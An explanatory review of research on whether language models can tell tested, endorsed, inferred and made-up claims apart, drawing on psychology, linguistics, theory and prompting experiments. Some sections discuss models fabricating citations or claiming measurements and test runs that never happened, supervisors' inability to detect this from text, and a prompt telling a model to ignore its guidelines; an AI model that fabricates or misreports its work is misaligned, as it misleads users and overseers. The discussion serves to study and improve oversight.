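# Teaching language models to track whether a claim was tested or only read

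## What it means to know how a claim was established

The evidential status of a claim is how someone arrived at it, whether by testing it, accepting it from others, reasoning, or making it up. Language models produce claims of all these kinds, and readers usually cannot tell from the wording which kind they are reading. Researchers want to know whether anything inside the models reflects these differences, and whether training could make models report them correctly.

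A model can arrive at the same true sentence, "Benzoic acid melts at 122 °C", in several ways. If the model has just measured the melting point with a laboratory instrument it controls, the claim is *tested*, meaning that someone has checked it by an observation, experiment, measurement or program run whose result could have contradicted it. If the model gives the value on which handbooks agree, the claim is *endorsed*, meaning that experts or many sources accept it, whether or not the speaker knows of a test. If the model works out the figure from the melting points of similar compounds, the claim is *inferred*, meaning that it follows by reasoning from other claims and nobody has checked the result. If the model produces a number that looks right for an organic acid, with no source, test or derivation behind it, the claim is *self-generated*.

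The statuses can overlap. The handbook value is both endorsed and tested, because it goes back to measurements made by other people. An inferred or made-up value becomes tested once a chemist heats a sample. Speakers can also know about the same test more or less directly. A model that ran the measurement through a tool has the reading, while a model that learned of it from a paper has only a report, and depends on the chemists' honesty and the care of everyone who copied the number. A claim's *provenance* is the record of where it came from and who passed it on. If ten handbooks copied one early value, that value is broadly endorsed but was tested only once, or never if the first handbook printed an estimate. A tested claim can still be false. An impure sample melts at the wrong temperature, but measuring it is still a test because the result could have contradicted the claim.

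### How a model learns from text

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In the first, *pretraining*, they collect a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that the token that actually follows would get a slightly higher probability next time. This process repeats with one stretch of text after another.

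No step in this procedure depends on how the writer came by the claim. The sentence about benzoic acid raises the probability of "122" after "melts at" in much the same way whether it appears in a lab report, a quiz or a novel. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, write that language models "process all content as equivalent samples". Their example is Apple's Tim Cook, who is the subject of both serious biographies and the joke that "Tim doesn't cook anymore" on the web. The surrounding words do differ. A lab report has a methods section, and a model can learn which sorts of numbers tend to follow "we measured". But a fabricated lab report has the same patterns of wording.

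Gao and colleagues tried supplying some of the missing information. For the first 90% of training they put each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text, and for the last 10% they left it out, so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, matched the average score of an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. The addresses also steered it afterwards. On a set of common-sense questions it scored 60.9% with the trivia site factmonster.com in front of the question and 53.6% with the message board 4chan. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a follow-up, likewise found that web addresses sped up pretraining, but saw no such effect from quality scores or topic labels. (Gao and colleagues had reported that topics written by a model work as well.)

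Models can evidently use source information when developers supply it. But a web address reveals little about how a claim was established, because one website can hold measurements, hearsay and jokes. Gao and colleagues tested a variant with scrambled addresses and concluded that the main benefit comes from grouping documents by source. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also raised scores.

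*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers may again train the model to predict the next token, this time in sample conversations that people have written. Or they may have the model write several answers, let people or programs score them, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score for an answer of "122 °C" then depends on whether it is right, or looks right to the person scoring it, and not on whether the model recalled, derived or guessed the figure. Even when the score comes from running a program, as it can for computer code, training changes the weights slightly but adds no record that the program was run. Developers could choose data that reward a correct account of where an answer came from, but they would have to do so deliberately.

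A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state from its weights alone. Its *context* is the text available to it while it answers: the prompt, the conversation so far, fetched documents and the results of tools. The context can hold a record that the weights lack, such as an instrument reading that the model can copy and point to. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, asked six models whether a word had come from the user or from the model itself. All six identified their own words without error while those words were still in the context. The researchers attributed this to lookup, which requires no judgement about sources.

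Where a model found a claim does not determine the claim's status. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (Karakaş and Şimşek, 2026) lists the possible bases of a model's claim as direct input evidence, retrieved documents, parametric memory, inference and unsupported generation. Retrieved documents and parametric memory are places where a model finds claims, and either can contain claims of any status, just as a fetched page may report a measurement or a rumour.

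### Being right, being calibrated and knowing the source

A model can be usually right, or suitably unsure, without being able to tell where its claims come from, though these abilities are easily confused. A model is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out true, so that about 70% of the claims it puts at 70% are true. *Discrimination* is the ability to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones, even if the probabilities themselves are inaccurate. A model that answers a thousand questions, gets 700 right and puts every answer at 70% is calibrated but has no discrimination. One that puts all its true claims at 99% and all its false ones at 98% discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated.

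Suppose a model gets 95 of a hundred melting points right, but it is poorly calibrated because it gives each answer a 50% probability, and it attributes each to a measurement that never took place. A second model guesses the melting points of a hundred obscure compounds, gives each guess a 20% probability and gets twenty right. Its probabilities are calibrated, but most of its answers are wrong and it presents them all as handbook values. A third model uses a faulty thermometer that reads ten degrees too high. It correctly attributes every figure to the instrument, but every figure is wrong and it states each with 99% confidence.

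Philosophers have long argued over whether knowledge requires justification. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) set out five definitions of knowledge and work out what each would require of a language model. One defines knowledge as true belief that fits with the speaker's other beliefs. Another also requires a justification. Defenders of both deny that a lucky guess is knowledge, the first because a guess is not a belief and the second because it lacks a justification. Fierro and colleagues suggest that a model's justification might be a link back to the training data, a written-out derivation, a cited source, or perhaps the probability that a calibrated model assigns to the claim.

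The last candidate, calibrated confidence, is the doubtful one here. The chemist can use a well-calibrated 95% to decide how far to trust a melting point. But if the laboratory discovers that the thermometer was faulty, the chemist needs to know the source of each claim to find the ones that relied on it. A speaker can also be right about a claim and wrong about its source. In an old counterexample that Fierro and colleagues retell, John sees a dog in a field, mistakes it for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, hidden from his view, so his belief is true, but his reason for it is not what he thinks it is.

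### How people judge where a memory came from

People have a similar problem with their own memories. Psychologists call judging where a remembered item came from *source monitoring*, and much of the research builds on a framework from Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), *Source Monitoring*. Its central idea is that people have to infer a memory's source from what the memory is like, because memories carry no label naming it. In an example from Garrison, Bond and colleagues (2017), *Monitoring what is real*, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it was on the radio. People also go by plausibility. According to *Source memory for advertisements*, someone who recalls a statement with a left-wing slant may attribute it to a left-wing newspaper simply because the two fit together. Such inferences work well as long as the usual pattern holds. The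 failures that Johnson and colleagues discuss include cryptomnesia, in which a person mistakes a remembered idea for a new one of their own, and cases in which people absorb fiction into what they believe to be fact.

*Reality monitoring* is the special case of telling perceived items from self-produced ones, and a person can get this wrong even for an item they remember well. Garrison and colleagues tested it in 45 people with familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". Participants either saw or heard the whole pair, or were given only the first word and had to imagine the second. Later they were given the first word again and asked whether they had perceived its partner, imagined it, or never met the pair before. They recognised pairs better when they had supplied the second word themselves (89.8% against 82.8%). But when they mistook the source, they were more likely to take an imagined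 word for a perceived one than the reverse.

Even a correct memory of the source may not be enough to tell fact from fiction. *Memory of Fictional Information*, a theoretical paper, gives the example of an educational children's book that mixes fact and fantasy. Readers who remember the book still have to work out which was which. Conversely, most people know that unicorns are fictional without recalling any book about them.

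The comparison with models is limited. *The neural signature of reality‐monitoring* (Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues, 2023) describes the cues that people rely on: real perceptions leave more sensory detail, while imagination leaves traces of mental work. A model that learns a melting point from text has no memory of a thermometer to compare with a memory of a handbook, because both reached it as words.

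### Languages that mark the source of knowledge

Some languages require speakers to show how they know what they are saying. An *evidential* is a word or ending that does this. English has "reportedly", which is optional. In Tariana, a language of the Brazilian Amazon, "the dog bit the man" needs a suffix to show whether the speaker saw it, heard it, assumed it or learned it from someone else. The linguist Alexandra Aikhenvald (2023), in *Speaking about knowledge*, counts five obligatory markers in Tariana and says that more than a quarter of languages have evidentials. Aikhenvald's earlier book *Evidentiality* (2004) uses examples from over 500 languages.

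Turkish has a smaller contrast. *Ahmet Ali'yi gördü* and *Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş* both mean that Ahmet saw Ali. The ending *-dü*, a form of *-di*, traditionally suggests that the speaker witnessed the event, while *-müş*, a form of *-miş*, suggests that the speaker inferred it or heard about it. Karakaş and Şimşek, who tested language models on the contrast, caution that these meanings are approximate because context and the speaker's stance also affect the choice of ending.

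Evidentials mark the source of a claim separately from confidence in it. Aikhenvald insists that they have no direct connection with truth or reliability, and notes that a liar can mislead by choosing the wrong one. Speakers can also dispute each other's evidentials. In an exchange in Wanka Quechua, a language of Peru, one person accuses another of having entered a house, using the marker for hearsay. The accused scornfully asks who says so, and the accuser answers that lots of people saw it, now using the marker for direct evidence. Aikhenvald knows of no similar practice for markers of certainty, which express a personal attitude that others tend not to dispute.

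These markers don't match the four statuses exactly. A marker for reports covers both a laboratory result and a rumour, although Mamaindê, another Brazilian language, separates second-hand from third-hand reports. Aikhenvald lists six meanings that recur across languages, including seeing, inference and hearsay, but none is for a claim the speaker has just made up, so a speaker who makes one up has to use a marker meant for something else. Languages also differ in how they treat reading. Tariana speakers mark what they have read as assumed, as they do general knowledge, whereas speakers of Shipibo-Konibo, in Peru, mark it as reported. Both mark what they have watched on television as seen. A language model gets most of its claims from text, so labelling nearly every sentence "reported" would tell its users very little. They would need to know what the people behind the report had done to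 establish the claim.

### What different kinds of study can show

Theoretical work can set limits on what any learner, however capable, could recover from text alone, but it cannot settle what a particular model does. To study that, researchers often use prompting experiments, in which they keep a claim fixed, change the stated basis for it and check whether the model's answer changes. A change shows that the model responds to words about evidence in its context, but not whether it also tracks how the claims stored in its weights were established.

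Memory studies test whether a model can name the origin of an item, often after a delay. Activation studies look for the same information in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. If researchers find it there, they still have to alter those numbers and watch the output to learn whether the model uses it. In training experiments, researchers choose the texts, so they know the true origin of each claim. These experiments can show what a model is able to learn under those conditions, but the skill may not carry over to claims without labels. Training on the outcomes of predictions may also improve calibration without teaching the model anything about sources.

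Citation studies compare a model's statement with the document the model cites for it. A match shows the document supports the statement, but the model may have had the claim in its weights and found the document afterwards. The evidence is often more direct with agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. If an agent reports that its code passed a test, a complete log shows whether the test ran and what the result was. It is much harder to tell from a log why an agent reported a test that never ran.

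## Theory: what text alone can reveal about whether a claim was tested

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, compares a calibrated laboratory test with a language model that has only read lab reports. Either can produce the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If the laboratory's figure is wrong, the error can be discovered through the calibration log, the reference standards or a later use of the result. The model may have written 3.2 only because such numbers are common in lab reports. The sentence is the same in both cases, so a reader who has only the sentence cannot tell whether anyone measured the lead.

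### The argument that training on text loses the distinction

If measured and invented values led to identical text, pretraining on either would produce the same model, however much text there was. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the argument to physics. The web contains physics textbooks, but also misconceptions, science fiction and jokes, and a model that learns from statistical regularities "can only learn that certain patterns are more frequent". Frequency is a poor guide to whether a claim was tested, because people may repeat a rumour more often than a measurement. Models also have few chances to compare sources during training. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in language models, notes that they often don't see several documents at once, let alone several on one subject.

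In a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020), an octopus taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages of the two people stranded there without seeing either island. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus, which has only the form of the messages, has no access to what they are about. Reynolds leaves the dispute about meaning open and argues more narrowly that a fact that never enters the cable traffic cannot correct what the octopus sends. If one islander reports that a spring is safe to drink from, the octopus can learn to repeat this. But it cannot taste the water, and it can find out whether the islander did only if somebody mentions it.

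### Traces that tests leave in writing

Text can carry the results of tests because people who ran tests wrote much of it. Chemists measured melting points, found mistakes in each other's figures and dropped the bad ones from their handbooks, and a model trained on those handbooks inherits the corrections. Reynolds calls this inherited constraint *derivative answerability*, as opposed to *live answerability*, in which a new error can still change what the system produces. A model inherits this constraint only if the writers made their corrections in response to the facts, and not to please an audience or a party. Propaganda can leave patterns in a model that are just as persistent as those left by scientific literature.

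Reynolds also predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of a practice better than specific details such as quotations, identifiers and lists of authors. A model could then accurately describe what chemists usually measure but cite a nonexistent paper as the source.

A text predictor can learn to distinguish different kinds of writers, and use the difference, without any labels. Andreas (2022) showed this with a toy experiment in *Language Models as Agent Models*, which imagined an encyclopedia written by three types of author. Some believed one set of statements, some believed another set, and the rest believed everything in both. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 articles of ten statements each, with no indication of who had written which. A simple classifier that read the network's internal state after five statements identified the author's type with 98%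 accuracy. When Andreas set that internal state to the average for one type, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time.

But nothing in the encyclopedia indicates which authors were right. Andreas could have swapped which set of statements was true without changing a word of the articles, and training would have produced the same network.

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove a related result, that a language model's probabilities, if perfect, are enough to determine which sentences entail which. The simplest version assumes that speakers choose at random among the sentences they believe. Suppose *x* is "John has at least two cats" and *y* is "John has a cat". Anyone who believes *x* also believes *y*, so after saying *x* such a speaker is exactly as likely to say *y* as to repeat *x*. This equality,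 p(*xy*) = p(*xx*), holds if and only if *x* entails *y*. A second version covers speakers who try to be both informative and brief.

Both versions require only that speakers believe what they say, not that they are right. The theorem therefore recovers logical relations among endorsed claims but does not identify who tested them. Merrill and colleagues also estimate that checking entailment between two four-word sentences by counting sentences in a corpus would take about 10 billion sentences, and about 10 million times as many for ten-word ones.

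Real text is less symmetrical than the toy encyclopedia, because testing often changes what people write. Suppose that writers give the instrument and an error range for 40% of the values they have measured and 10% of those they have not. Finding these details then quadruples the odds that the value was measured. If writers began adding them to unmeasured values just as often, finding them would no longer change the odds. How much text can reveal about testing therefore depends on how differently people write up tested and untested claims, which varies by field. The argument that text loses the distinction is correct only for claims that are written up the same way whether or not they were tested. For other claims, text carries some evidence of testing, though a forger can imitate it.

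### When a report counts as evidence

Philosophers who study *testimony*, or learning from what others say, ask what makes a statement evidence for its content. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) takes two conditions from this literature: the statement has to refer to the thing it supposedly reports, and that thing has to be among the statement's causes. If a friend at the window says that it is raining, the rain is part of why the friend spoke. A tape of someone saying "it is raining" has the same content but is not evidence of today's weather. One can test for the causal link by asking whether the report would have been different if the facts had been different and everything else, including the question, had stayed the same.

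Šekrst applied the conditions to what models say about their own consciousness, using two families of small models whose developers had published the training data and intermediate versions. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile, a pretraining corpus of 383 billion tokens. It occurs roughly 2,664 times per billion tokens in the sample dialogues used to fine-tune OLMo 2, a model with about a billion weights. The finished model denied being conscious in 23 of 25 answers to a plain question. It claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25 answers when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. It described a human day in 24 of 25 answers when asked to write a diary entry as itself.

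The models failed the conditions in different ways before and after fine-tuning. Before it, the word "I" in their output did not refer to the model. OLMo 2 called itself an AI mostly when it was continuing a story about a chatbot. After fine-tuning, the answers followed the framing of the question, and Šekrst found no evidence that they depended on any inner state they described. Šekrst concludes that the causal condition is "not met", which is a weaker claim than saying that no inner state plays a part. The conclusion applies equally to claims and denials of consciousness, since training on chosen dialogues accounts for both. People also learn how to talk about feelings, but there is independent evidence that what they say changes with what they feel.

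The same test works for reports about evidence. If a model writes "I measured the melting point", that is evidence of a measurement only if the model would have written something else had no measurement taken place. A model that has learned to write "I measured" because good lab reports contain the phrase would write it in either case. The causal chain is longer when the claim comes from the model's weights. A chemist's reading of 122 °C may have led to a handbook entry, and the entry to the model's answer. The answer then depends on the measurement, but the model may still be unable to report this, because its description of the source may have different causes from the number.

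### Why a probability does not give the status

Very different bodies of evidence can lead to the same probability, so a model that states only a probability, without describing its sources, leaves out how much evidence supports it. Suppose a chemist has tested 100 batches of acid from one supplier, of which 90 passed, and ten from another, of which nine passed. The chemist puts the chance that the next batch passes at 0.9 for both suppliers. If one more batch from each then fails, the estimate falls to 90/101, or about 0.89, for the first supplier and to 9/11, or about 0.82, for the second.

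John Maynard Keynes, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), called the missing quantity the *weight* of an argument, meaning roughly how much relevant evidence it rests on. New evidence increases the weight even if it lowers the probability. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later used *resilience* for the stability of a probability when further information comes in. The estimate from 100 batches has more weight and is more resilient. But resilience does not require weight, since a prejudice may withstand any number of contrary cases without resting on any evidence.

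Even a model that reported both the 0.9 and the 100 would not show whether the claim was tested or only read, because the hundred results might come from the chemist's own tests or from the supplier's brochure. Training the model with a scoring rule, which rewards probabilities according to what happens, would not help, because the rule gives the same score to every 0.9 with the same outcome. *Knowledization* (2026) reports an experiment with 6,000 test records. In 1,854 of them, a model had high confidence although the observations gave insufficient support. The confidence score also could not identify which source a claim came from.

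### Independent reports and copies

Provenance also affects what the probability should be. To see how, it helps to work with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A report's *likelihood ratio* is the chance of receiving the report if the claim is true, divided by the chance of receiving it if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and the *weight of evidence* of a report is the amount it adds to the log-odds:

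weight of evidence = log(new odds) − log(old odds) = log(likelihood ratio)

This differs from Keynes's weight, which grows with every relevant observation, whereas contrary evidence subtracts from the log-odds.

If a claim starts at even odds and each report has a likelihood ratio of 4, three independent reports raise the odds to 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If the second and third reports are copies of the first, then given the first report, they are equally likely to appear whether or not the claim is true. Each copy therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%. The wording of the three reports may be the same whether they are independent or copied.

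*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves a limit on what anyone can infer from reports alone. With two matching reports that are each right 80% of the time (a likelihood ratio of 4), the correct probability is 94% if they are independent and 80% if one is a copy. A reader who knows only the reports and their accuracy must give the same answer in both cases. The best compromise is 87%, which is 7 points off either way. Greater intelligence can't remove this error, because the reports don't contain the information needed to tell the two cases apart.

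Similar wording is unreliable evidence of copying. Two chemists may independently report a reading in identical words, and a model can rewrite one press release in ten styles. Bara tried a program that grouped similar reports and counted the groups. Changing the style of the reports moved the average count by 1.425, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources moved it by 0.04.

To measure the cost of ignoring shared sources, Bara had a small language model read memos about fictional companies and estimate their revenue. A formula then pooled the estimates as if they were independent, and gave a range that should contain the true figure 95% of the time. With one estimate per company, it did so 94.0% of the time. With 32 estimates from the same memo, it did so only 26.3% of the time, because the formula had grown far too confident. When 16 estimates came from 16 different memos, the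 figure was 92.7%, the same as for a formula that took the sources into account. (Whether models themselves discount copies is a matter for prompting experiments.)

It would also be a mistake to count all reports from one source as a single report, since a second reading may catch something that the first one missed. In Bara's mathematical model, the memo differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², and each reading of the memo adds its own error with variance ν². The precision of *m* readings together is then

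1 / (σ² + ν²/*m*)

More readings shrink the second term towards zero but don't change the first. If a thermometer reads ten degrees too high, thirty people who copy its display correctly will all record the wrong temperature. Copies of one language model also tend to misread a document in the same way. Bara estimated the correlation between their reading errors at 0.719, so rereading removes less error than the formula suggests.

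A record of provenance would remove much, but not all, of this uncertainty. Bara notes that two datasets with no common ancestor may still share a hidden flaw, and that people who want to look independent can falsify the record. Even when asked only to paraphrase a report, a language model may also correct or extend it using knowledge stored in its weights, which then act as another source whose own origins nobody has listed.

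### What a supervisor can verify from the output

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, ask a related question about honesty. Someone asks a model what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. The honest response is to give the conclusion if the study exists and to decline to answer if it doesn't. A *supervisor*, who may be a person or a program, has to judge from the text of the response alone whether the model was honest.

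Mason and Anand prove two theorems. The first concerns a model whose response depends only on the question. They call such a model honest if it gives the correct answer with probability at least 1 − ε when there is one, and declines with probability at least 1 − ε when there isn't. No such model can be honest if ε is below 0.5. Because the question is the same in both situations, so are the probabilities of the model's responses. An honest model would therefore have to give the answer and decline with probabilities that add up to at least 2(1 − ε), which is more than 1 when ε is below 0.5.

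The proof assumes that the model is the same in both situations. If Dr. Yamamoto's study existed, papers citing it would probably be in the training data, and training would produce a different model. The theorem therefore applies most clearly to facts that had no effect on the training text, such as the existence of an obscure paper or an event that happened after the text was collected.

In the second theorem, the model can read documents, but the supervisor can do only a limited amount of checking. Suppose the model gives a plausible conclusion for the study, and checking it would exceed that limit whether or not the study exists. The supervisor then sees the same thing in both cases and gives the same reward, so training adjusts the model in the same way. Mason and Anand conclude that no learning procedure based on such rewards can teach the model to give that answer when it is right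 and decline when it is not. Adding more judges would not help if they all read the same text, because the text contains nothing that distinguishes the two cases.

Mason and Anand checked the proofs in Lean, a programming language for verifying mathematics. For the second theorem, the Lean proof establishes that the adjustments are identical, and they argue informally that learning therefore fails. That inference is open to doubt, because a supervisor could reward the model for declining on questions where it is easy to check that the documents contain no such study, and the model might then also decline on questions where checking is hard. The theorem shows only that feedback on the uncheckable answer itself cannot teach the difference.

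Their experiments suggest that a model's stated confidence can be worse than guessing at separating correct answers from fabrications. In four families of models (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral), stated confidence tended to be higher for fabrications than for correct answers. The *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen fabrication, ranged from 0.28 to 0.36, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

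The text was still informative despite these figures. A supervisor who knew about the reversal could score 0.64 to 0.72 by trusting the less confident answers. Response length alone gave an AUC of 0.63, since fabrications tended to be longer. The theorems describe cases in which the text is identical, but many fabrications in the experiments looked different. The four models were small, with 4 to 8 billion weights, so their confidence reports are weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

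Mason and Anand propose giving the supervisor some of the numbers the model computes as it generates the text, as well as the text. They used the *entropy* of the model's probabilities for each next token, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one token and high when it is spread over many. On 200 questions, half of them unanswerable, entropy gave an AUC of 0.757. Without any checking, 75.8% of the responses were acceptable. Checking 30% of the responses raised this to 87.6% when the supervisor chose which to check by length, and to 90.2% when choosing by entropy.

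The gain is modest, and the signal is hard to interpret. Entropy was lower for invented citations than for real ones, the reverse of the expected pattern, and the paper's captions are inconsistent about which direction is normal for other fabrications. Entropy also measures the model's confidence rather than its evidence, so a rumour repeated on thousands of websites may produce entropy as low as a measured constant does.

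### Models with tools and logs

The first theorem does not cover a model that searches for Dr. Yamamoto's study before answering, because its response depends on what the search finds. Mason and Anand remark that the impossibility still holds with retrieval and tool use as long as the supervisor sees only the final text. This does not follow from their proof, which applies only when the response depends on the question alone. They also say that a model with documents could in principle behave differently in the two cases. Even so, a supervisor who reads "I searched and found the study" cannot tell from that sentence whether a search took place.

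If the software that runs the tools logs every search and its result, a supervisor who can read the log has evidence beyond the model's text. Mason and Anand say their result does not cover systems that reveal retrieval records or secure provenance records. The log has to come from the software, because a log written by the model would just be more output text. The supervisor also needs time to read the log and a way to know that it is complete. The company running the system holds the log, so it decides whether anyone else can check it.

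Under these conditions, the supervisor can compare the claim "I measured 122 °C" with an entry from the instrument. The entry can show that the measurement took place and what the reading was, but not that the thermometer was accurate. Reynolds adds that a check can run and still correct nothing, as when a thermometer's drift alarm goes off and everyone ignores it. The check must also be independent enough not to repeat the original error and specific enough to show what needs fixing.

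Running tests during training, as developers do for code, is a weaker remedy. The model may write better code, but the tests don't cover what it produces after training. As Reynolds points out, a model that learned arithmetic with a checker grading its answers still cannot tell anyone whether a figure it gives today is right. That figure has to be tested, and the user needs a record of the test.

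### Why a text predictor might track truth anyway

Limits on what a supervisor can see do not determine what a model represents internally. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for counting something inside a model as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They have also argued that a system that only predicts words could still track the truth. They compare it to an investor who cares only about profit, who can still have beliefs about companies because accurate beliefs are a good way to make a profit. Similarly, distinguishing true statements from false ones might help a model predict text.

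For example, lab reports, handbooks and exam answers mostly agree that benzoic acid melts at 122 °C because that is its true melting point. A model that has stored this value could predict the figure in all three kinds of text, including in reports it has never seen.

Levinstein and Herrmann treat whether language models have beliefs as an empirical question, since accurate beliefs bring no advantage in some situations. One difficulty is that predicting text rewards knowing what people will write. Where nearly everyone repeats a mistake, the best predictor repeats it too. A model might therefore track whether a statement is widely believed, or both true and widely believed, and on most topics this would look just like tracking truth. Checking that the model's probabilities are coherent cannot rule this out. The probabilities that a statement is and is not "true and widely believed" must add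 up to 1, just as the probabilities of a statement and its negation do.

The argument also doesn't show that a model tracks which claims were tested, because a model could separate true claims from false ones perfectly without recording which ones people had tested. But the argument can be extended to cover this. Writers tend to follow a measurement with an error range and a guess with a qualification, so a model that can tell the two apart should predict the next words better. Andreas's network did something similar when it inferred the type of author from the first few statements. However, this advantage arises while the model is reading a document that contains the clues. A model could gain the full advantage and still store the melting point in its weights without any trace of whether the figure was measured or guessed.

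## Prompting experiments: do models notice and use signs of how something is known?

A prompt can state that someone checked a record, that a neighbour said so, or that the observer has been right seven times out of eight. Researchers can ask a model what the basis for a claim is, or they can change the basis and see whether the model's answer to another question changes. Many models name the basis correctly when asked but don't use it when making a judgement.

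### Confirming what someone believes

In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) studied whether models distinguish facts from beliefs and knowledge. Unlike a belief, knowledge has to be true. Their benchmark, KaBLE, uses 1,000 statements, half of them true, in each of 13 tasks, for a total of 13,000 questions. In one task, the model judges whether a statement is true. In another, the user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?", with the options yes, no and undeterminable. The right answer is always yes, even if X is false, because the user has stated that belief.

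The team later tested 24 models. According to Nature Asia's press release on the results, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since GPT-4o in May 2024 were on average 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one, compared with 38.6% for older models. The models tended to correct the user instead of answering the question. The newer models were about 91% accurate at checking facts, for both true and false statements. They also had little trouble with other people's beliefs ("Mary believes that X"), where their accuracy fell by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older models.

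Given the result for Mary, the newer models can probably tell a belief from a fact. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, looked for another explanation. They gave the first-person task to ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions, including "suppose", "was told", "read online" and "am 80% confident". For each expression, they subtracted accuracy on false claims from accuracy on true ones. Averaged over the models, this gap was 28 points for "believe", 49 for "am certain" and 50 for "vaguely remember". For "seriously doubt" it was −14, so the models did worse when the user doubted something true. We would expect this if the models were judging whether the doubt was correct instead of whether the user had it.

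The models' written reasoning often shows the same mistake. In one example, the user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Google's Gemma 3 12B pointed out that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim, and answered no. In a sample of 9,000 answers, 42.9% relied mainly on such fact-checking. When the claim was false, only 25.1% of the fact-checking answers were right, compared with 75.8% of the other answers.

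Those figures alone do not show that fact-checking caused the errors, because some prompts might encourage both. Nguyen and Salim therefore reminded the models that the job was not fact-checking. This raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", while an instruction to check facts first lowered it to 37.2%. They conclude that the models can do the task but confuse it with fact-checking.

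KaBLE's finding therefore still describes what many models do by default, but it is not evidence that they lack the concept of belief. The default behavior also varies greatly between models. Without the reminder, Gemma 3 27B confirmed 97% of false beliefs, while Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, confirmed 33%. With the reminder, Qwen confirmed 96%. Nguyen and Salim did not test closed commercial models.

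The reminder helped less with "vaguely remember", raising accuracy on false claims from 33.4% to 62.0%. This result matters more for evidential status than the one for "believe", because "vaguely remember" describes where the user's claim comes from. For example, an assistant taking notes for a witness would have to record that the witness vaguely remembered a red car, even if the assistant had good reason to think the car was blue.

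Nguyen and Salim also intervened on *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens as it generates new ones. They reduced attention from the answer to the disputed claim. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while accuracy at judging whether the same claims were true fell only from 83% to 80%. None of the other nine models improved by more than about a point, and one got worse.

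### Learned, or only heard

KaBLE tests whether models can report a basis for a claim, but not whether they believe the claim less when the basis is weak. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured the latter directly by giving models the same sentence either as something they had learned or as something someone had said.

In Jhang's example, wet ground and people carrying umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should make rain less likely. Each test item similarly describes a scene and gives a statement about it, along with one sentence that supports the statement and another that undermines it. A model first gives the probability of the statement from the scene alone. In separate calls, it then gives the probability again after reading one of the two sentences, with the same wording introduced by either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said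 that".

The measure is how far the probability moves in the right direction, averaged over the two sentences. If *p*₀ is the probability from the scene alone, *p*₊ the probability after the supporting sentence and *p*₋ the probability after the undermining one, the movement is

*s* = ½[(*p*₊ − *p*₀) + (*p*₀ − *p*₋)] = ½(*p*₊ − *p*₋)

A model that goes from 60% up to 80% in one case and down to 30% in the other has an *s* of 25 points, and the starting 60% cancels out of the calculation.

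Jhang planned 23,400 such calls and repeats across 15 configurations, each a model with particular settings and a particular way of running it. When the sentence was presented as something learned, *s* was between 16.1 and 28.9 points, so every configuration responded to the content. Changing the wording to "Someone said that" reduced *s* by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15. The other two showed no clear reduction, with *s* falling by 0.9 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and rising slightly for Qwen3.5-4B.

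In the first seven configurations that Jhang studied, the reduction was roughly 5% to 25% of the original movement. This experiment can't show whether that is too little, because the item writers recorded only which way each sentence should push the probability, and no one measured how far it moves human readers. A small discount is reasonable if most of what people say about everyday scenes is true. In the terms of the previous section, the right size depends on the likelihood ratio of an anonymous remark, which the prompt doesn't specify. The comparison wording isn't neutral either, because "you learned" implies that the sentence is true.

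In all seven of those configurations, answers also moved the wrong way more often after "Someone said that". These reversals rose from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo-2, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, and from 9.2% to 11.7% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Jhang argues that this differs from discounting the source, which should shrink the movement without reversing it. Models may have learned that people often say "someone said" to signal doubt, or they may reason about the conversation and why anyone would say such a thing.

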